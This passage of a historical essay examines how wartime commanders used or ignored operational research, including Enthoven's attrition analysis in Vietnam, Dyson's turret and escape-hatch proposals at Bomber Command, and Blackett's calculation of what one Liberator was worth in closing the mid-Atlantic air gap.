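General William Westmoreland commanded American forces in Vietnam from 1964 to 1968. He planned to kill enemy soldiers faster than North Vietnam and its southern allies, the Viet Cong, could replace them. In April 1967 he told President Lyndon Johnson that his forces had apparently reached this "crossover point" in most of the country. He was asking for up to 200,000 troops beyond the 470,000 already planned.

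In May Alain Enthoven, a former RAND economist who ran the Pentagon's Office of Systems Analysis, advised the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, that the extra troops would not win the war. Enthoven estimated that the enemy could replace about 3,300 losses a week. On the most favourable assumptions, 200,000 more Americans would raise enemy losses to about 3,700 a week, and at that rate it would take around ten years to destroy the enemy's forces. Those assumptions were that losses would grow in proportion to the number of American troops and that the unusually good results of early 1967 would continue. If results fell back to the 1966 average, the enemy would lose only about 2,100 a week, which it could sustain indefinitely.

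Enthoven's main objection was that the enemy could largely choose how many people it lost. His analysts had studied reports of 56 engagements from 1966:

| How the fighting began | Engagements |
|---|---|
| Enemy attacked a defended American position | 17 |
| Enemy ambushed or surrounded a moving American unit | 13 |
| Enemy fired on troops as they landed by helicopter | 7 |
| Americans came upon a hidden, fortified enemy position | 7 |
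| Americans ambushed a moving enemy unit | 5 |
| Americans attacked a position they already knew about | 3 |
| Both sides met by chance | 4 |

The enemy had the initiative in the first four groups, which make up 44 of the 56 engagements, or 79 per cent. If its losses became too high, it could attack less often and avoid American patrols. More American troops would then spend more time searching for an enemy unwilling to fight.

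These reports are suggestive, but 56 engagements are a small sample, and officers may have been more likely to write detailed accounts of battles in which the enemy surprised them. Starting a battle also didn't give the Viet Cong control over its casualties, because a commander who chose when to attack an American base could not choose how quickly aircraft and artillery would respond.

Changes over time are more convincing. By the official American count, enemy deaths rose from about 88,000 in 1967 to about 181,000 in 1968, while the number of American troops in Vietnam grew by only about a tenth. Deaths rose mainly because the enemy launched the Tet offensive and further large attacks in 1968. It then relied more on small attacks, and its losses fell. The counts were unreliable and often included civilians, but the errors would have had to grow enormously in one year to produce such a jump.

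In reply, Westmoreland made a serious case that he had to pursue large enemy units, whatever this did to the rate of attrition, because they would otherwise threaten towns and villages. He also blamed political limits on the war, which prevented him from attacking the enemy's bases and supply routes in Laos and Cambodia. He thought that with more troops and fewer restrictions he could stop the enemy from choosing when to fight. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, disliked having civilians in Washington analyse military operations and tried to limit the circulation of the office's regular report on the war.

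The restrictions on the war support Enthoven's conclusion more than Westmoreland's. If enemy troops could retreat to places Americans were not allowed to enter, they could control their losses. Westmoreland might have been right that a wider war would change this, but he asked for troops while the restrictions were still in force.

Johnson sent about 55,000 more troops, far fewer than Westmoreland wanted, but did not order a different strategy. In *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), Enthoven and his colleague K. Wayne Smith complained that the government had done too little analysis of the war. A review for President Richard Nixon in 1969 concluded that the enemy chose the time and place of about three-quarters of battles. Enthoven's old office contributed to the review, so it is not wholly independent support for his finding.

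The political scientist John Mueller gave the best argument in Westmoreland's favour in a 1980 article on the search for a "breaking point" in Vietnam. He calculated that the communist side had lost about twice the share of its population in battle that Japan lost in the Second World War. Hardly any country in modern times had accepted such losses, so in 1965 an American general could reasonably have expected North Vietnam to give up.

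Westmoreland and Enthoven disagreed about what more troops would achieve, though neither wanted people killed to no purpose. By the middle of 1967, Westmoreland's expectation was much harder to defend, and on the evidence available he was probably wrong. A better explanation of that evidence might not have changed his mind, since he went on defending his strategy after the war.

### Why the practices lasted

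Concentrating the bombers had been good advice until the Germans changed their methods. American generals had similar grounds for relying on attrition, since superior firepower had worked against Germany and Japan. Past experience did not support the limit on convoy size. Waters (2023), in *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945*, argues that English and Dutch commanders had known the value of large convoys since the 17th century. He also found a mathematical study of convoy defence by a reserve officer named Appleyard, which the Admiralty had printed in 1918 and then ignored.

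Waters helped to write the navy's history of the Atlantic campaign and was a passionate advocate of convoys, so his account of what earlier commanders knew may be too generous. But he saw first-hand how easily the navy forgot. He recalls that officials were arguing about convoy size again when he was preparing to leave the Admiralty some years after the war.

The navy's statistics also understated the benefit of convoys, because they counted a ship as lost in convoy even if it sank after its escort had left. This obscured evidence that scientists later needed. Churchill had the method corrected early in the war, but Waters says that a scientific adviser had the old one restored against the naval staff's wishes. Waters's editor identifies the adviser as Cherwell. Waters was openly hostile to Cherwell, however, and did not know whether the relevant file had survived.

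Dramatic losses influenced commanders more than frequent small ones. In November 1942 U-boats sank 15 of the 42 ships in convoy SC107. A disaster like that makes large convoys seem reckless, but Lloyd's survey of convoy losses shows that U-boats very rarely sank more than eight ships in one convoy. Ships sailing alone sank one at a time, so no single sinking looked like a failure of policy. Bomber crews likewise feared collisions, although night fighters destroyed far more aircraft. In Vietnam, reports of enemy dead made each battle look like progress, even when the enemy could replace its losses.

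None of these commanders had a regular way of testing an accepted practice before it failed. Bomber Command knew how to run such a test, because it had tried two methods of applying de-icing paste on different halves of its force. In the winter of 1943 it could have sent a single stream on some nights and divided the bombers on others, choosing between the two by lot for similar targets. Headquarters could have done this without first agreeing that the single stream no longer worked.

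## Gun turrets and escape hatches: advice about bomber crews' lives

Some of Bomber Command's scientists wanted to change the bombers as well as the tactics. Dyson and Smeed, his superior, proposed removing two gun turrets from every heavy bomber and leaving the two gunners on the ground. By Dyson's own account, nobody pressed the idea on Harris. It was also less certain to save lives than Dyson later suggested, though it has become the best-known story of good wartime advice that had no effect.

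### The proposal

A heavy bomber had a crew of seven. Dyson and Smeed thought the gunners were of little use at night because they rarely saw the fighter that shot them down. The turrets were heavy and stuck out into the airflow. Dyson believed a bomber without them would fly 50 miles an hour faster and spend much less time over Germany. In memoir passages reproduced on 429sqn.ca, he adds that losses depended mainly on whether German controllers could get their fighters into the bomber stream before it reached the target. Faster bombers would have given the controllers less time to do this.

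Dyson does not explain the figure of 50 miles an hour, which looks too high. The power an aircraft needs to push through the air rises roughly with the cube of its speed. To fly at 250 miles an hour instead of 200 on the same power, a bomber would have to lose nearly half its air resistance, since 1.25 cubed is 1.95. Two turrets can hardly have accounted for that much. But the proposal could have saved lives even if it had not made the bombers faster.

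### How far the loss rate could rise

Suppose that a share p of bombers with turrets goes missing on each raid, and a share q of bombers without them. In 1,000 sorties, 7,000p men go missing with turrets and 5,000q without. Removing the turrets therefore reduces the number of missing men if

5q < 7p, or q < 1.4p.

At an unchanged loss rate, two-sevenths fewer men would go missing. The change would cost more men only if it raised the loss rate by more than 40 per cent, for example from 5 per cent to above 7. These are the results for 1,000 sorties:

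| | Loss rate | Bombers missing | Men missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| With turrets | 5% | 50 | 350 |
| Without turrets | 4% | 40 | 200 |
| Without turrets | 5% | 50 | 250 |
| Without turrets | 6% | 60 | 300 |
| Without turrets | 7% | 70 | 350 |
| Without turrets | 8% | 80 | 400 |

Some missing men survived as prisoners, but gunners were less likely to survive than most of the crew. *Survivability rates of Crew Positions*, on 429sqn.ca, gives survival rates for early 1943. At those rates, flying without gunners would have led to more deaths only if the loss rate rose by more than 42 per cent for Lancasters or 43 per cent for Halifaxes.

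A commander also had to care about the aircraft. If the loss rate rose from 5 to 6 per cent, 50 fewer men would go missing, but so would ten more bombers. For a commander who treats a bomber as worth v men, removing the turrets makes sense only if

(5 + v)q < (7 + v)p.

The loss rate can rise by only 20 per cent if a bomber is worth five men, and by only 13 per cent if it is worth ten. Giving some weight to aircraft was not callous, because a smaller force would have to fly more raids to do the same damage, and every raid put crews at risk.

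At a loss rate of 7 per cent, the same number of men would go missing as before, but they would all come from the five still flying in each crew. Each man's chance of completing 30 operations would fall from 21 to 11 per cent.

### Did the guns protect the bombers?

In 1943 some crews held their fire when they saw a fighter, hoping to go unnoticed. According to the Government of Canada's *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After*, Harris called this "timorous and deluding". He thought a fighter was unlikely to attack a bomber whose crew had shown they were alert. Air Vice-Marshal Ralph Cochrane, who commanded No. 5 Group, told his crews to fire on every enemy aircraft, even one that showed no sign of attacking.

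There was soon evidence against them both. In trials with a captured German night fighter, a Halifax could often escape by making a diving turn and then climbing quickly. No. 4 Group complained that other bombers were firing at its Halifaxes far too often. On 2 October headquarters reversed itself and announced that guns "must take second place" when a crew saw an enemy aircraft.

The research section's study of No. 5 Group supported the new policy. The section linked the group's readiness to fire with more attacks and remarked that the group had "not benefitted" from its aggression. According to the Air Ministry, most of the shooting between bombers came from mistaken identification. The section recommended warning crews not to fire at aircraft they had not identified.

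These findings count against using the guns freely, but a gunner could be valuable without firing. Bomber Command Museum Archives says the gunner's main job was to keep watch and tell the pilot when to take evasive action. Many gunners finished a tour without ever firing at an enemy. On the way to Leipzig on 20 October 1943, fighters attacked one Canadian Lancaster seven times. The rear gunner repeatedly saw them coming, usually from 400 yards or more, and opened fire as the pilot turned away. The crew bombed the city and brought the damaged aircraft home.

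Smeed's interviews could not reveal how often this happened, because he was talking to men whom the Germans had shot down. If gunners were good at saving the bombers whose attackers they saw, most of the crews who were shot down would have seen nothing. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Attacks by fighters | Bombers shot down |
|---|---|---|
| Gunner sees the fighter in time | 40 | 4 |
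| Gunner does not see it | 60 | 36 |
| Total with gunners | 100 | 40 |
| Total if nobody keeps watch | 100 | 60 |

Nine out of ten crews shot down would report that they never saw the fighter, yet the gunners would have saved 20 of the 60 bombers that would otherwise have been lost. Dyson's observation that gunners rarely saw the fighters that shot them down is therefore weak evidence that the gunners were useless.

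The proposal might still have saved lives in this example, because gunners could do little about anti-aircraft fire. 429sqn.ca's *Bomber Command Summary of Sorties and Losses 1939-45* attributes 2,278 losses from July 1942 onwards to fighters, 1,345 to flak and 112 to collisions and other accidents. Fighters caused about 61 per cent of these losses, or about three bombers in every hundred at a loss rate of 5 per cent. Without lookouts, losses to fighters would rise to 4.5 in every hundred, and the total loss rate to 6.5 per cent. In 1,000 sorties, 325 men would go missing instead of 350, but 15 more bombers would be lost.

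For gunners to be worth carrying on the basis of crew lives alone, they had to save about two in every five bombers that fighters would otherwise have destroyed. A further 2,072 losses had no known cause. The required share falls to about a third if fighters caused all of these, and rises to about a half if they caused none. If bombers flew faster without turrets, the required share would be higher still.

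If a fighter driven away by an alert gunner simply attacked another bomber, as Bomber Command Museum Archives suggests it often would, the gunner had saved his own crew partly by shifting the danger to another. But gunfire could also protect other bombers. A German radar operator who flew over Berlin in August 1943 recalled that his crew fired on three bombers but could not attack carefully, because gunners in other bombers were shooting at them. Bomber Command Museum Archives' *Bomber Command Aircrew Chronicles* also credits good gunners with forcing fighters to shoot from long range, which spoiled their aim.

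The Germans could have adapted too. Once they knew the bombers had no rear guns, even a less skilled pilot could have flown up close and taken time to aim. Dyson and Smeed estimated the gunners' value from a war in which German pilots had to avoid them. But gunners probably became less useful as more German fighters carried upward-firing guns. The RAF Museum notes that the Lancaster's large bomb bay left no room for a turret underneath, from which someone could have watched for these attacks.

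### Evidence from other aircraft

The Mosquito, a light bomber with a crew of two and no gun turrets, is the obvious comparison. Bomber Command Museum Archives' *Aircraft of Bomber Command* gives loss rates, including crashes in Britain, of 0.8 per cent of sorties for Mosquitoes and 2.4 per cent for Lancasters. Multiplied by crew size, these rates come to about 1.6 men per 100 sorties for Mosquitoes and 17 for Lancasters.

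The Mosquito's main protection was its speed. Its night-fighter version could outrun every German night fighter except the He 219. A Lancaster without turrets would still have been slower than the fighters, even if it gained 50 miles an hour. Mosquitoes also carried much lighter loads and often flew small raids to distract the defences. Their record shows that a bomber could survive without gunners if fighters had trouble catching it, but Dyson and Smeed were proposing to remove the turrets from a bomber that fighters could still outrun.

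The Stirling shows how little guns could do for an aircraft with poor performance. It had turrets, like the Lancaster and Halifax, but could not fly as high. On the Berlin raid of 31 August 1943, Bomber Command lost 16 per cent of its Stirlings and about 6 per cent of its other aircraft. These losses give some support to trading guns for performance, but they do not show how much performance the RAF would have gained by removing turrets, or whether a little more speed would have helped as much as more height.

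Flying Lancasters with and without turrets on the same raids would have provided much better evidence. With 1,000 sorties by each kind, a rise in the loss rate from 5 to 7 per cent would have been almost twice the typical difference due to chance. A rise that large would have meant losing about 20 more bombers but no more men. The trial would still have left some questions open, because gunners in the surrounding aircraft would have given the bombers without guns some protection, and the Germans might not have changed their methods for so few aircraft.

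Bomber Command could also have removed the turrets and kept one man as a dedicated lookout. Each bomber would then have carried a crew of six rather than seven, so fewer men would have been lost unless the loss rate rose by more than 17 per cent. The research section did recommend a much smaller change to the armament. It found that 2,000 rounds were enough for the rear turret in 99 per cent of combats, although the stowage could hold 10,000, and it advised carrying no more than 3,000 on night raids. This would have made a bomber that had been carrying the full amount lighter by nearly 400 pounds.

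### Why the proposal never reached Harris

All the section's advice went to Harris through its head, Basil Dickins, who in Dyson's words "took a dim view" of removing the turrets. Dyson says Dickins never had the courage to argue for it seriously. The recommendation therefore failed because Dickins decided what Harris would hear, not because Harris overrode it.

Dyson contrasts Dickins with Blackett. Blackett could threaten to resign because he had a university job waiting, and the admirals respected him as a former naval officer. Dickins, a career civil servant, had neither advantage. To illustrate his low opinion of Dickins, Dyson recalls seeing him look at a map of a poor raid on Frankfurt, with a three-mile circle around the aiming point. Few bombs had fallen inside it, so Dickins told a sergeant to draw a five-mile circle before the map went to Harris.

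If Dyson remembered this correctly, Dickins was making bad news look better, which is worse than declining to champion a junior colleague's idea. But Dyson was about 20 at the time, had little opportunity to see what passed between Dickins and Harris, and published the story 35 years later. The Essen report that Wakelam found also shows that Dickins passed on at least some unwelcome news.

Harris also accepted advice about crews' lives, and Dyson himself probably contributed to it. In the spring of 1944 Dyson and a Belgian professor, J. F. Cox, took turns flying at night in an old aircraft to measure the brightness of the sky. Route planners wanted to keep bombers out of the long summer twilight, when a fighter could see a bomber against the bright part of the sky much more easily than the bomber could see it. That June the section proposed splitting a force of 300 bombers attacking the Ruhr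 into six waves on different routes, and Harris agreed.

Harris was less receptive to advice that might weaken his attacks. In autumn 1943 R. V. Jones, who had pioneered the RAF's electronic intelligence, suggested smaller raids that would finish before German controllers could recover from their mistakes. Three smaller raids by Lancasters that October lost between 0.8 and 2.7 per cent of their aircraft, while raids by 500 or more bombers on a single target lost about 5 per cent. Harris kept to large raids because he wanted to destroy each target in as few visits as possible. There was some room for disagreement about the evidence, because the weather and the distance to the target also affected losses.

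Removing the turrets would not have required smaller raids, and the weight saved could have gone into bombs. Harris might therefore have agreed to at least a trial, and Dyson thought he "might even have listened". But Harris might have objected that the morale of unarmed crews would suffer, or that headquarters could not risk higher losses on a guess about speed.

Dickins may have had these doubts himself. The head of a research section has to reject some of his staff's ideas, and this one rested on an optimistic estimate of speed and a sample of crews who had been shot down. But he could have given Harris the proposal with his objections, or recommended a trial. From the break-even calculation alone, Harris would have learned that the turrets had to prevent a great many losses to be worth the lives of the men in them.

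### Getting out of a Lancaster

Dyson shared an office with Mike O'Loughlin, who was angry about the escape hatches crews had to parachute through. The research section found that 11 per cent of the men missing in Lancasters survived as prisoners, compared with 17 per cent for Stirlings and 29 per cent for Halifaxes. It suggested that the RAF consider a new hatch in the rear floor of the Lancaster, redesign the existing hatches so they would not jam, and give crews more practice in emergency drill.

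O'Loughlin blamed the width of the hatch, which was 22 inches in the Lancaster and 24 in the Halifax. In bulky clothing and a parachute harness, two inches could make a difference. But the figures for January to June 1943 suggest that there was more to it:

| Position | Lancaster crew surviving | Halifax crew surviving |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 9.6% | 20.8% |
| Bomb-aimer | 13.2% | 31.4% |
| Mid-upper gunner | 8.5% | 27.3% |
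| Rear gunner | 8.0% | 23.4% |
| Whole crew | 10.9% | 29.0% |

The bomb-aimer, in the nose near the forward hatch, and the rear gunner, at the opposite end of the aircraft, were both far more likely to survive in a Halifax than in a Lancaster. The research section thought that Lancasters might break up more readily in the air, which would reduce everyone's chances, and that their narrow fuselage was hard to move about in. Lancaster crews may also have had trouble getting out because they flew higher and had to take off their oxygen masks to leave.

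In *Problems in bombing policy and aircraft design*, an interview recorded in 1998, Dyson attributes the loss of about 40 per cent of the crews to small hatches. He compares a British survival rate of about 12 per cent with an American rate of about 50 per cent. He had been more careful in his memoir, where he acknowledged that the Americans flew by day, when crews might have had more warning and could find their way out more easily. The Halifax, which flew at night like the Lancaster, is a better guide to the survival rate the Lancaster might have achieved. The gap between the two aircraft's survival rates was 18 percentage points. In six raids of 1943 and 1944, the gap between Lancasters and the other heavy bombers was only nine points.

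Closing the whole 18-point gap would have saved 1,260 men for every 1,000 Lancasters lost. If the hatches accounted for only a quarter of the gap, enlarging them would still have saved about 315 men, without removing any guns or changing how the bombers fought.

### Why uncontroversial advice failed

An education officer who served at Bomber Command's headquarters in 1944 later recalled hearing that modifying so many Lancasters to make escape easier would take too much effort away from operations, and that retooling the factories would cut the supply of new aircraft. If those were the reasons, someone was weighing crews' lives against bombing, although no known calculation compared the number of men saved with the number of sorties lost.

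The objection to recalling existing aircraft was stronger than the objection to changing new ones. At a loss rate of 4 per cent, half of any group of bombers would be lost after 17 operations. A new hatch fitted on the production line would therefore have spread through the squadrons fairly quickly as replacements arrived. It is unknown whether the factories could have introduced it without serious delay.

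Dyson's two accounts of the outcome differ. In the memoir he writes that O'Loughlin struggled for two years and "ultimately" succeeded, but in the 1998 interview he says O'Loughlin had not succeeded when the war ended. Both could be true, since O'Loughlin joined the section in July 1943 and two years would have taken him past the German surrender. A headquarters report on escape arrangements, which contains the survival figures for early 1943, is dated 19 May 1945.

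Indifference at the top cannot be the whole explanation, because a safety measure that Bomber Command demanded also failed. In September 1942 the research section found that about a quarter of the German aircraft shot down over Britain had fallen in flames, and suggested that British losses were similar. It thought that most fires began when a shot ignited the air and fuel vapour in a partly empty tank. Filling the empty space with nitrogen would prevent this. The Royal Aircraft Establishment, the government's aviation laboratory, fired one incendiary bullet into each of two such tanks, and both exploded.

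Trials and discussions continued until April 1943, when Bomber Command asked for nitrogen systems in all its four-engined aircraft as soon as possible. The work had the highest priority, but the first aircraft with the system did not operate until April 1944, and defects then forced the RAF to withdraw it. Little more had come of the idea by the end of the war. If the system had prevented even half of a quarter of losses, it would have saved 125 of every 1,000 bombers lost, with 875 men aboard.

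Harris needed only one message to tell every group to stop weaving over the target, but a working nitrogen system or a wider hatch depended on designers, manufacturers and officials who had other urgent work and did not answer to him. The research section could identify the danger, but it had no authority over them either.

The section had also recommended better emergency drill, which required no factory work. Concern about morale may have stood in the way. Dyson recalls that headquarters discouraged crews from discussing how to bail out and kept the survival rates secret from the squadrons. Lancaster crews had less reason to practise getting out if they did not know that only about one in nine of them would survive being shot down.

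## Bombers over Germany or over the Atlantic

Harris also fought to keep long-range bombers from other commands. In 1942 and early 1943, U-boats did much of their damage in a part of the Atlantic that most patrol aircraft could not reach. The four-engined bombers that could reach it were the kind Harris wanted for attacking Germany. In February 1943 Blackett calculated that one such aircraft protecting convoys would save about 16 merchant ships. By then the government had officially given convoys priority, but only after refusing most of the navy's requests for nine months.

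### Who could move a bomber

The air gap, the area without air cover, stretched about 600 miles from Greenland towards the Azores and was 300 miles wide. The best aircraft for closing it was an American bomber, the B-24 Liberator, with extra fuel tanks and fewer guns. It could fly 700 to 1,000 miles from its base and still spend a third of its time near a convoy. For most of 1942 Coastal Command had a single squadron of about ten of them.

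*Britain and the Delay in Closing the Mid-Atlantic "Air Gap"* (Goette, 2005) traces the navy's attempts to get more aircraft. In February 1942 the Admiralty asked for nine squadrons of American bombers. The Air Staff refused, and in April a Cabinet committee gave Coastal Command eight Liberators. In May the minister for the navy, A. V. Alexander, asked Churchill for the loan of two squadrons from Bomber Command. Churchill refused after consulting Harris, who said he needed them. In June Cherwell suggested that Coastal Command fly its existing aircraft more often, but most could not reach the gap.

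The foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told Parliament that dividing the air effort was a matter for the prime minister and ultimately the War Cabinet (Hansard, 1943). In practice, Harris could go straight to Churchill. The physicist Bernard Lovell recalled for Web of Stories that a meeting had seemed to give Coastal Command some new radar sets, until Harris telephoned Churchill and had the decision reversed. Lovell heard this second-hand, but Bomber Command did get priority for the radar.

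The Americans controlled the supply of Liberators. In March 1942 Portal warned Churchill that the US Army's air force might cut Britain's share if the RAF used heavy bombers for patrols over the sea. The US Navy also wanted Liberators, and sent many to the Pacific. By July 1943 it had 209, while Coastal Command had 37 of the very-long-range type, according to the Royal Navy's official historian, Stephen Roskill, in *The Battle of the Atlantic*.

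Coastal Command made the shortage worse. It received 32 Liberators between July and September 1942 and could have modified them to reach the gap, but it gave them a shorter range and sent them to hunt U-boats in the Bay of Biscay, which the boats crossed to and from their French bases.

Churchill changed his mind in November, after U-boats had sunk 94 ships in a month. He convened a Cabinet Anti-U-boat Warfare Committee whose decisions bound every ministry. Sir Philip Joubert, the head of Coastal Command, told it that 40 very-long-range Liberators would close the gap. On 18 November the committee put protecting shipping ahead of bombing Germany and ordered the conversion of 33 Liberators. But the work was slow, and only two had entered service by early February.

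### What one Liberator was worth

Blackett's calculation went to the committee on 5 February 1943. MacKay (2023), in *Slide-Rule Strategy*, reproduces it. Blackett started by comparing convoys with and without air cover:

| | Days | Ships sunk | Ships sunk per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without air cover | 43 | 75 | 1.74 |
| With air cover | 38 | 24 | 0.63 |

Air cover therefore seemed to save 1.11 ships a day. It had taken 147 sorties over the 38 days, or 3.87 a day, so the number of sorties needed to save one ship was

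3.87 ÷ 1.11 = 3.5.

A Liberator lasted about 45 sorties over the Atlantic, so it would save 45 ÷ 3.5, or about 13 ships, in its lifetime.

It would also sink U-boats. Crews had made 43 attacks in the 147 sorties, and about 8 per cent of attacks sank the boat. Over 45 sorties, that comes to

45 × (43 ÷ 147) × 0.08 = 1.05 U-boats.

Blackett counted each U-boat sunk as three more ships saved, which brought the total to 16. MacKay does not know where the figure of three came from, but most of the total does not depend on it.

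An aircraft could save 13 ships without sinking anything because a U-boat was faster than a convoy on the surface but slower underwater. A U-boat forced to dive by an aircraft usually lost the convoy. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, wrote in his war diary in September 1942 that aircraft had made his boats lose contact at dusk, which spoiled their best chance to attack during the night.

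### How far to trust the figure

The days with air cover were not a random sample, because Liberators could go only to convoys within their range and in weather they could fly in. U-boats also gathered where aircraft could not go. Blackett's comparison therefore exaggerated what the aircraft achieved if more U-boats surrounded the convoys without cover, but understated it if Coastal Command sent its few Liberators to the convoys in most danger.

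Luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference. If each sinking were independent, chance would typically shift the difference by about 0.24 ships a day. But sinkings came in clusters, because one pack of U-boats could sink a dozen ships. Even if this doubled the effect of chance, the observed difference of 1.11 ships a day would still be more than twice as large. And if air cover prevented only half as many sinkings as Blackett thought, a Liberator would still have saved nine or ten ships.

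The figure of 16 ships per Liberator is also an average, and an additional aircraft may save far fewer. At the same rate of flying, covering all 43 uncovered days in Blackett's sample would have taken 166 sorties and saved about 48 ships. Four Liberators could fly that many sorties in their lifetimes. Coastal Command needed far more than four, because several convoys might be in danger at once and many aircraft were always under repair. But once it could cover every threatened convoy, another Liberator would save few ships. In February 1943, it had about 14 available on an average day, far too few to provide that cover.

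Blackett's paper had no equivalent figure for bombing Germany. MacKay thinks 45 Liberator sorties over Germany would "certainly" have achieved less than saving 16 ships, but he does not calculate how much less. The closest comparable figure came from Cherwell's dehousing paper, which implied that a bomber would make 2,000 to 4,000 Germans homeless in its lifetime if half its bombs hit towns. Comparing this with saving 16 ships would have required an estimate of how much each would shorten the war.

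The case for sending some aircraft to protect Atlantic convoys did not depend on that estimate, even for someone who cared only about bombing Germany. Bomber Command's fuel came to Britain by tanker, and Goette points out that U-boats might have sunk enough tankers to ground the bombers.

### Harris's reply

Harris told the committee that there were so many U-boats that the proposals before it would prevent a share of their successes "so small as to be negligible". He was probably objecting to the Admiralty's request for 190 more long-range bombers to patrol the Bay of Biscay, because Weapons and Warfare describes a memorandum he wrote on 29 March after that request. MacKay instead presents his remark as an answer to the Liberator calculation. The Biscay plan, which Williams and Blackett had worked on, included a prediction that the patrols would sink 22 U-boats a month. Slessor, who had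 just taken over Coastal Command, called it "slide-rule strategy of the worst kind". MacKay applies this phrase to the Liberator calculation too, but Slessor wanted aircraft to protect threatened convoys.

Harris's claim about the number of U-boats could be checked against evidence, and results in the Bay gave it some support. During a week of intensive patrols in late March, 41 U-boats crossed the area, and 115 aircraft sank one and damaged another. After Dönitz ordered his boats to surface by day and fight back, aircraft sank 26 in 97 days, or about eight a month, with roughly half the force the planners had wanted. This was well below the forecast but not negligible.

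The claim was wrong for convoys. An aircraft was still useful when more U-boats surrounded a convoy, because it could force many of them to dive. In September 1942 a single Liberator forced eight U-boats to dive near one convoy, which lost no ships while the aircraft was there.

Harris also said that bombing was seriously disrupting U-boat construction. From January to May 1943, British and American aircraft flew 3,414 sorties against German U-boat yards and lost 168 aircraft. According to Roskill, this had no appreciable effect on the Atlantic battle at the time, and no bomb destroyed a completed U-boat in a German yard until April 1944. But Harris was right when he protested in January that bombing the U-boat bases in France was a waste of effort. The Admiralty insisted on the raids, and the Allies lost another 98 aircraft there by the end of May. No bomb ever penetrated one of the concrete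 shelters.

These claims rested on Harris's belief that bombing could win the war. In August 1942 he wrote that Coastal Command was cutting the enemy's veins one by one when bombers could "cut the artery". The evidence available in March 1943 could not confirm or refute this forecast. Bomber Command had only just received better navigation equipment and marker bombs, so Harris could reasonably say that earlier raids were a poor guide to future results.

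Later evidence counted against Harris. *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945* (Webster and Frankland, 1961) quotes him promising in November 1943 that wrecking Berlin would mean losing 400 to 500 Allied aircraft but would "cost Germany the war". Germany kept fighting after the attacks on Berlin that winter, and its arms production rose steeply.

Harris also had an interest in the outcome, since he would have had to give up the 190 bombers. But whether he was wrong depended on his claims about U-boats and bombing, not on that interest.

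### Arguing for one's own command

Organisational interest can affect a decision without anyone lying. A commander knows his own force's successes best, and is likely to question evidence more closely when it supports shrinking that force. Looking for officers who argued against their own command's interest is one way to judge how much this matters.

Slessor opposed a plan that would have given Coastal Command 190 more bombers. He was partly annoyed that the Admiralty had not consulted him, and within weeks he had signed a request to Washington for 72 American aircraft for the same purpose. Harris's behaviour is harder to interpret. His own crews would have bombed the French ports, so by objecting he was protecting his freedom to choose targets, not just the size of his force. F. F. Inglis, the RAF's head of intelligence, thought Harris was sincere to a fault. In *Copy letter, F.F. Inglis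 to Arthur Tedder, 5/11/43*, Inglis (1943) described the rightness of Harris's aim as "his obsession", though he also believed that Bomber Command's offensive was doing more to win the war than any other.

The navy had interests too. Roskill's chapter on the earlier dispute, *The Priority of Maritime Air Operations, 1942*, describes how the Admiralty asked for more aircraft and operational control of them at the same time. The Air Ministry agreed that Coastal Command needed the aircraft, but it feared that the navy's and army's demands for control would split the RAF into three. The dispute over control made it harder to decide on the merits how many aircraft Coastal Command should get.

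The Australian representative in London, S. M. Bruce, suggested a small committee with the authority to settle such questions. This became the Anti-U-boat Warfare Committee, where Churchill heard Harris, Slessor and the Admiralty together on 31 March 1943. Weapons and Warfare recounts that he ruled that aircraft were most useful protecting threatened convoys and bombing Germany, and that any more aircraft for the Bay would have to come from America.

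### Closing the gap

Goette credits Blackett's reports with persuading Portal, who decided in March to convert all 90 Liberators the RAF was about to receive. President Franklin Roosevelt also asked where the US Navy's Liberators had been during that month's heavy losses, and the Americans agreed to a plan to provide 255 for the North Atlantic. *The area bombing of Germany in World War II* calls the scientists' views decisive in diverting bombers to the war against U-boats, while McCue thinks that Blackett's analysis made little headway and that American insistence settled the matter. The analysis and the American pressure probably both helped speed up deliveries, but the committee had already changed the policy in November.

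About 20 very-long-range Liberators were operational at the end of March, and the number reached 41 during the spring, almost exactly what Joubert had asked for. U-boats sank 108 ships in March and 56 in April. In May the Allies destroyed at least 41 U-boats, and Dönitz withdrew the rest from the main convoy routes. From January to May, U-boats sank only two ships in Atlantic convoys while an anti-submarine aircraft was present.

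Aircraft do not deserve all the credit, because escort carriers and groups of extra warships arrived at about the same time. *Numbers are Essential*, a study of the campaign that spring, says that air cover and three more warships together ended the attacks on convoys SC 122 and HX 229 in March. Two later convoys show what each could do:

| Convoy | Air cover | Merchant ships lost | U-boats sunk |
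|---|---|---|---|
| ONS 5 (April–May) | Intermittent | 12 | 7, of which surface ships sank 5 |
| SC 130 (May) | Almost continuous when threatened | 0 | 5, of which aircraft sank 3 |

Roskill credits the Liberators, the carriers and the extra warships. He also thought that Britain had narrowly escaped defeat in the Atlantic, and that a defeat would have been due mainly to the lack of two more Liberator squadrons. Goette goes further and argues that closing the gap earlier would very likely have prevented most of the losses and brought the Normandy landings forward by several months.

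Lloyd and colleagues, who credit many gradual improvements besides air cover, doubt that the battle was so close. A government statement in Hansard on 2 June 1943 supports them. It reported that even in March the Allies had gained more shipping than they lost, thanks to American shipyards. None of these historians puts a number on how much air cover contributed to the victory. The evidence that air cover saved many ships is much stronger than the evidence that it saved Britain from defeat.

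### Bombing as a drain on Germany

Bombing could be worthwhile without breaking German morale. Germany had to keep fighters, anti-aircraft guns and their crews at home when its armies needed them, and had to use workers for repairs. Harris argued similarly in March 1943 that losing 190 bombers would stop the offensive for four months and leave the Soviet Union to do all the fighting.

Rising arms production does not refute this defence, because production might have risen faster without the bombing. Webster and Frankland conclude that the raids of 1943 destroyed a considerable amount of arms production, but that the loss was small compared with the increase in output.

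Dyson estimated in MIT Technology Review that Bomber Command took up about a quarter of Britain's war effort, and he told Web of Stories that the damage it did to Germany was worth roughly half what the bombers had cost to build. He did not show how he worked this out, and a figure for damage leaves out the guns and fighters that Germany kept at home.

Even if the offensive as a whole was worthwhile, that did not justify refusing the forty aircraft needed to close the gap. At the start of 1943 Bomber Command had just over 500 aircraft ready with crews on an average day. Forty was about 8 per cent of that force, and Germany would have needed nearly the same defences against the other 460. Harris had a much better case for refusing the 190 bombers requested for the Bay, which were more than a third of the force.

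## When the dispute was about whose lives counted

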